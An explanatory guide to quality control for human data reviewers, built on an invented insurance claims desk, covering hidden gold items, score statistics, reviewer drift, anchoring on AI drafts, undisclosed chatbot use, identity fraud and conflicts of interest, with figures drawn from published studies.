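The main check is a hidden gold item, a case with a known answer that looks to the reviewer like any other. In the invented example, the claims desk could put 20 gold items a week into each reviewer's queue, at a weekly cost of £40 per contractor or £200 per investigator. The desk needs a steady supply of new items because reviewers talk to each other and remember odd claims. Most can come from recently closed investigations.

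The hidden items, like the entry test, should include additional hard cases. If a reviewer who is right 90% of the time starts referring nine in ten honest claims with handwritten receipts, her score falls only to about 86% when those claims make up 5% of her hidden items, but to 70% when they make up 25%.

Two other checks don't need an answer key. The desk can have the reviewer re-judge a few of her claims from some weeks ago, and it can have a colleague who hasn't seen her answers judge a random sample of the claims she reviewed.

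A third signal is the share of claims each contractor refers, which takes no extra work to collect. If the desk hands out claims at random, contractors with the same standard should refer about the same share. With the error rates used for the routing rule, a contractor would refer about 25% of claims, and over 400 claims chance would move that figure by only about 2 percentage points. A contractor who refers 35% has almost certainly changed her standard or never shared it. The figure doesn't establish whether she or her colleagues are right, so somebody then has to read her claims.

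### How much a weekly score shows

If a reviewer is right with probability $p$ on each of $n$ hidden items, the standard error of her score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a reviewer who is 90% accurate, the standard error of her score is about 7 percentage points on 20 items and 3 points on 80. On 20 items, she can easily score 95% one week and 80% the next even if her accuracy hasn't changed. The table gives the chance that she scores below 80%.

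| True accuracy | One week, 20 items | Four weeks, 80 items |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 37% | 43% |
| 70% | 76% | 97% |

A reviewer who is always 90% accurate has a 4% chance of scoring below 80% in any one week, and an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 50 weeks. In a pool of 20 such reviewers, at least one would score below 80% in about three weeks out of five. An employer that dismissed people for one low weekly score would eventually lose most of its good reviewers, and those who stayed would worry more about the hidden items than about the difficult claims.

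Small declines take much longer to confirm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the desk would need about 250 items, or three months of monitoring. A sensible rule for the desk would be:

1. Each week, act only on a collapse. If a reviewer gets 12 or fewer of 20 right, pause her queue and talk to her the same day. A reviewer who is 90% accurate has about a 1 in 2,400 chance of scoring that low.
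2. Every four weeks, add up the 80 items. If she has fewer than 64 right, a supervisor reads every item she missed and retrains her, and the desk keeps her new labels out of the training data for now.
3. If she also gets fewer than 64 right in the next 80, suspend her from that kind of claim.
4. Whatever her total, look into three or more mistakes of the same kind.

The 80% line suits ordinary claims. Investigators who look for polished forgeries need a lower one, as they did in the entry test.

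### Suspension and appeal

A suspended reviewer should see the items she missed and be able to dispute them. If 5% of the gold answers are wrong, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time will disagree with them on 14% of items, and she will be right on about a third of those. Someone who did not write the gold answers should hear the appeal. If she wins, the desk should correct the gold answer and rescore everyone who answered that item.

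*Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of labelled car adverts, used a language model to relabel all 5,440 records and help decide whether to exclude any of its 44 annotators. A rule fixed in advance flagged annotators only if they agreed poorly with both the model and other people. It flagged nobody, because few records had a second human label. The researchers then removed two annotators for poor agreement with the model alone, one on 6 records and the other on 24. Scores from so few records would not justify removing them. Reading every one of those records gave a better justification, because it showed that both annotators had misunderstood the task. For example, they had linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a steering wheel.

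When the desk suspends a reviewer, it should also recheck a sample of her labels from the weeks before her score fell, and go further back if that sample has too many errors.

### Drift in a real document review

*Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, describes how experienced reviewers went wrong in a lawsuit worth about $1 billion. The administrators of a failed Irish insurer were suing its former auditors, and barristers had to sort documents for the other side. The barristers worked in pairs or fours with the same briefing. Each also judged a tenth of their partner's documents, so that supervisors could quickly notice when two people disagreed.

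In one review, four barristers labelled documents that software had chosen as likely to be relevant. As the relevant documents ran out, three of them marked fewer and fewer as relevant. By the 35th batch, they were marking 3%, 25% and 59%, while the fourth was still marking 100%. He didn't mark fewer than half as relevant until the 50th batch, long after the others had finished.

Different reviewers drifted in the same way on different topics. Harbison and colleagues think a reviewer would come to associate certain words with relevance, usually wrongly, and then apply that private rule even though the correct one was in the briefing notes. The drift seemed more common the longer a review went on. The shared documents exposed it quickly but did not stop it, and the team concluded that little could be done to correct it.

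That conclusion may be too pessimistic. The team describes these as general observations from a project designed to compare software, and the project did not test remedies such as frequent feedback on settled examples. Its quality checkers were also a poor substitute for an authority. They were solicitors who knew the case well, but they disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other. If checkers have no agreed standard, they cannot use one to correct a reviewer who has drifted.

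### How the surrounding cases change a reviewer's answers

A reviewer's standard can also shift because the organisation has changed what it sends her. In *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, Roegiest and Cormack (2016) had people judge the same test documents mixed with different sets of other documents. People marked the test documents relevant 54% of the time when the other documents were random or borderline, but 42% of the time when software had picked the others as likely to be relevant. Roegiest and Cormack found no substantial difference in how long the judgements took, so timing would not have revealed the change.

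Harbison and colleagues had the opposite impression, that barristers became more willing to accept doubtful documents when a set contained many relevant ones. The laboratory result is stronger evidence because it came from comparing judgements of the same documents, whereas the barristers used two systems that showed them different documents. The direction of the effect may still vary between tasks. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists who read a test set with far more cancers than usual found more of the cancers, and raised more false alarms, than the original screening had. But they knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers, which may also have made them readier to call a case suspicious.

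On the claims desk, about 8% of the claims sent to one contractor need investigating, compared with 26% of those sent to another. The same person might therefore apply a different standard in each queue. The desk should compare reviewers only with others on the same queue, and measure everyone again after any change to the routing rule.

### Feedback to reviewers

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of giving feedback over about a year. Annotators wrote difficult conversations with a chatbot that answers from a set of documents, and corrected its answers. Seven of them worked for IBM and could message the IBM researchers running the study and get a personal reply. Another 40 worked for an outside firm, and all their questions and comments went through a representative who met the researchers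 weekly.

In the pilot, both groups wrote conversations that were too easy. After feedback, the direct group improved much more.

| Average per conversation | Direct, pilot | Direct, main task | Indirect, pilot | Indirect, main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 3.7 | 7.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Answers corrected | 1.5 | 7.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Different passages used | 4.0 | 17.1 | 4.5 | 7.3 |

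Reviewers accepted 87% of the direct group's conversations and 69% of the indirect group's. The 69% overstates the quality of the indirect group's work, because the outside firm's own checkers had already rejected 309 of its 800 conversations. If the reviewed sample was typical, only about 42% of the indirect group's original work passed both checks.

The researchers acknowledge that this was not a controlled study. The direct group had more experience and was paid hourly, while the outside annotators were paid only for accepted conversations, which rewards finishing quickly. The direct group spent 60 to 75 minutes on each conversation, compared with 30 to 45 for the outside group. The direct group also did the final reviewing, so it may have favoured conversations written in its own style. The similar pilot results make it harder to attribute the whole gap to skill, but they don't separate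 the effect of feedback from that of pay.

Practice alone did not correct misunderstandings. Of the ten surveyed outside annotators who had written more than 100 conversations each, three still described the steps in the wrong order. All seven people in the direct group gave the correct order. The researchers also learned from the direct group's questions which instructions were unclear, and improved the outside group's training videos accordingly.

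The desk could send each reviewer a short weekly note about two or three of her mistakes, with the evidence she missed and a way to reply. The examples should come from second reviews or from gold items that the desk is about to retire, because an item can't fairly test reviewers once its answer has been explained to them.

### When the policy, the model or the pool changes

Regular monitoring works only while the right answers stay the same. If the insurer decides that inflated prices no longer deserve an investigation, some gold answers become wrong, and the reviewers who follow the policy most consistently will seem to fail. The desk should correct the gold answers first, explain the change, and then requalify reviewers with a short test made up mostly of affected claims. It should also record which version of the policy each label followed, so that it can find and replace the outdated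 ones.

When a new model is introduced, at least the reviewers who correct its drafts also need to requalify. The old model may have misspelled names, while the new one may write without spelling errors but occasionally invent a policy clause. Reviewers who were good at catching misspellings have not shown that they can catch invented clauses.

Replacing reviewers can change what the model learns even if they all pass the same test. *CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used two trained coders' labels to tune a language model's instructions for judging how intimate a message to a chatbot was. With instructions tuned on the first coder's labels, the model agreed with her on 75% of new messages and with the second coder on 41%. With instructions tuned on the second coder's labels, it agreed with the second coder on 71% and with the first on 51%. The test had only 35 messages and the two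 coders disagreed unusually often, but the pattern held for both coders. When a reviewer leaves, the desk should have her successor label some of the same claims and settle the differences before giving the model the new labels.

### Reviewers who see the model's draft first

Many organisations save time by asking reviewers to check a model's answer instead of producing their own. This can lead to anchoring, where a person's judgement stays close to the first answer they see.

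Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how seeing a model's suggestions changed the labels people chose. They had 410 crowdworkers mark which themes came up in conversations about vaccination and local problems. For the vaccination conversations, the majority labels of workers who had no help overlapped with 40% of the model's suggested labels. When other workers saw the suggestions, the overlap was 81% to 87%. The number of excerpts marked with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 of 200 without suggestions to 19 with them.

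The suggestions also made the labels unsuitable for testing the model. Its F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels people made after seeing its suggestions. The workers didn't save any time, partly because they also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

The claims desk could overestimate its model's accuracy in the same way. Suppose the model recommends the wrong decision on 100 of 1,000 claims, and reviewers catch 31 of those mistakes and make none of their own. The other 69 are recorded in the data as correct answers. The model then agrees with the labels on 97% of claims but is right on only 90%, and training it further on these labels will reinforce the 69 mistakes.

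In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 crowdworkers checked supposed AI readings of greenhouse gas figures from company reports. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules. Anchoring on the suggestions can't explain all of the missed errors, because on one table with a difficult rule, 79% of workers rejected a correct suggestion. Many of them probably didn't understand the rules well enough to judge either way. The study had no group working without suggestions, so it can't isolate the effect of anchoring.

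Specialists are also vulnerable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives these shares of mammograms rated correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
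| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave readers more protection against false software findings in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. The share stayed at 63% for the most experienced readers, but each group supplied only 30 readings.

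Training reviewers in how AI fails may not be enough to stop them from accepting its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult a language model's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those offered sound ones. The trial had no group without a model, so some of the gap may reflect help from the sound recommendations rather than harm from the errors.

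### Judging before seeing the draft

The obvious remedy is to have reviewers record their own answers before seeing the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who saw the AI's findings from the start agreed with 71% of the ones it flagged, compared with 65% for those who judged first. On findings where experts seldom disagree, radiologists who judged first were slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). These differences are small and come from a small study.

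A drawback of judging first is that people rarely change their minds afterwards. The radiologists revised only about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. People who do revise may do so for a poor reason. Some of the trainee radiologists in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* changed their ratings because the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked, but others trusted the AI more than themselves. An organisation should therefore keep both the reviewer's first answer and the revised one, and use the first to test the model.

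A team can send disagreements between its reviewers and the model to someone else. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on what short texts reveal about the speaker, annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own. An expert later reviewed disagreements and found several cases where the model's label reflected a clue the annotators had missed, such as a remark about food that showed the speaker was vegetarian.

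The extra time required depends on how much time drafts save. The two groups of veterinary radiologists took almost the same time on average, 189 and 191 seconds an image, but individuals varied too much for the study to rule out a moderate difference. Drafts saved little time in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), where annotators marking the meaning of sentences accepted only 7% of the machine's labels unchanged. In the breast screening study, however, AI support cut reading time from 21 seconds to 13.

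If a draft saved the desk's investigators the same 38%, checking a claim would take about 6 minutes instead of 10. If they judged the claim before seeing the draft and then spent a minute comparing the two, it would take 11 minutes and cost nearly £5 more. The desk could pay for this on every claim in its test set and on a random sample of the rest, and let reviewers see the draft first on the others. Some of the hidden items should then be drafts with known mistakes, so that the desk can measure how many each reviewer misses.

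### Reviewers who use a language model themselves

Reviewers can also use a language model without telling anyone. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of crowdworkers had used one to summarise medical abstracts. In a later study with colleagues, they put the rate on a summarising task at about 30%, and roughly halved it by asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to copy and paste. Both figures are for low-paid writing work with early models, so the rate among specialists in 2026 could be very different. The problem has also reached professional projects. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), several contractors who were helping to train ChatGPT reportedly lost their jobs for using AI tools, and agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors audit their work for AI use.

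When reviewers take their answers from a chatbot, the organisation pays specialist rates for something it could buy for pennies, even if the model's answers are better than the reviewers' own. It also loses the independence that second reviews and votes rely on. If three contractors paste a claim into the same chatbot, their agreement is worth about as much as a single answer. On a claims desk or in a hospital, they may also have disclosed confidential records to another company.

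Software that claims to recognise AI-written text is a weak basis for accusing a reviewer of using a model. Suppose 10 of 100 reviewers use a model, and a detector flags nine of them and 5% of the other 90. About a third of the people it flags will be innocent. A safer method is to use gold items that popular models get wrong and good reviewers get right. It is worth talking to a reviewer who does well on other items but repeats the models' mistakes on these, especially if she uses similar words. A short session in which she shares her screen with a supervisor would then show whether she can do the work unaided.

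### False identities and credentials

The person doing the reviews may not be the person who passed the test. Gartner, a research firm, surveyed 3,000 job candidates in 2025 and found that 6% admitted to interview fraud, either by impersonating someone else or by having someone impersonate them. The survey covered ordinary job applicants and relied on them to admit fraud, so the figure is only a rough guide to the rate among remote professional reviewers.

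A scanned certificate is weak evidence because anyone can edit one. Many professions have a public register where an employer can check that a licence exists and is current. To confirm that the applicant is the person on the register, the employer also needs to compare the applicant's face, live, with a photo identity document, and to contact the applicant through an address or workplace it has found independently.

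Checks at hiring can't detect someone who later rents out her account. At unpredictable times, the desk could ask each remote reviewer to confirm her identity on video and judge 20 claims while a supervisor watches. If she usually scores 90% and now gets 12 or fewer right, bad luck is very unlikely to explain it. Nerves are a more plausible explanation, so the desk should give her a second session before drawing any conclusion.

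### The market for professional reviewers

Demand for specialists grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. A program can check whether code runs, but it can't judge a financial analysis as easily, so AI developers pay professionals to write criteria and grade answers. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports rates of $100 an hour or more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites advertised hourly rates of $400 for civil rights lawyers, $170 for some physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. It also reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a platform best known for academic surveys.

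Advertised rates can give the wrong impression of earnings. Mercor, one of the largest brokers, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each per day, the pay for an hour and twenty minutes of work at $100 an hour. Most contractors must be working short hours, earning much less than the advertised rates, or both.

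The work can also stop without notice. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese-language feature, follows a writer it calls Katya, who had lost work to ChatGPT. Mercor had an AI interview her, then required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Her project paused after two days and was cancelled a few days later, while she was saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the induction meeting. Afraid of losing this job too, she worked until she had to sleep. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes even the best-qualified contractors as expendable.

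An organisation that hires this way may never collect enough evidence to monitor reviewers properly. At 20 hidden items a week, the desk needs four weeks to estimate one reviewer's accuracy reasonably well, but Katya worked on her first project for two days.

### Whether better conditions produce better labels

Evidence on whether higher pay improves labels is mixed. Beck and colleagues offered half of their crowdworkers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small and most people had little chance of winning it, so this is weak evidence about pay in general. In the earlier studies they cite, paying for performance increased engagement in some cases and had no effect in others, and higher fixed pay did not consistently improve labels.

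A bonus can't help someone who doesn't understand the rules. Pay probably matters more for its effect on who applies and how long they stay, which a short experiment with crowdworkers can't measure. A desk that pays investigators too little will lose the ones with other offers, along with what it has learned about their accuracy.

There is a little more reason to worry about long hours. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argued that tired people may share a bias that more data will not remove, and Harbison and colleagues saw more drift as reviews went on. Neither source tested a limit on hours. The desk could do so with little effort by placing hidden items at random times of day and comparing results from the first two hours of a shift with those from the last two. It would have to pool everyone's results over several months, for the same reason it can't judge one person on one week's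 results.

Monitoring software is a poor way to measure quality. In Beck and colleagues' study, total time on the task barely correlated with accuracy, although slower workers did somewhat better after controlling for other differences. Logs of working time may help to expose a shared account, but if an employer uses them to judge quality, reviewers will learn to leave a claim open for the expected number of minutes.

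### Conflicts of interest

Staff who review a system that may replace them have a reason to make it look bad. A handler on the claims desk might, even without meaning to, reject sound draft notes or correct a note without explaining what was wrong with it. Harbison and colleagues describe how people's standards can shift when a result matters to them. To estimate how many relevant documents a review had missed, lawyers checked a sample of the documents the software had left unread. The fewer they marked as relevant, the better their review looked, and in one ambiguous category they marked almost none. When a different pair of lawyers did the check, the estimated success rate fell in some categories but rose in others, so independence alone did not make the results reliable.

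The desk can test whether handlers judge a note by who they think wrote it. It could take 200 sound notes, randomly label half as written by a colleague and half as written by the model, and ask a group of handlers to review them. If the handlers approve 90% of the notes labelled as a colleague's and 70% of those labelled as the model's, the label accounts for the difference, since chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 11 points. The desk should explain the test afterwards, because handlers will trust its other checks less if they find out on their own.

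The insurer should tell handlers what it plans to do with the model and, if it can, promise that nobody will lose their job because of the labels they provide. It should not choose reviewers because they like AI. In Beck and colleagues' study, sceptics were more accurate than enthusiasts because they let fewer of the AI's mistakes through, although they also rejected more correct answers. The insurer should also keep the final test away from anyone with a stake in the result, including both handlers who fear for their jobs and the manager whose bonus depends on launching the model.
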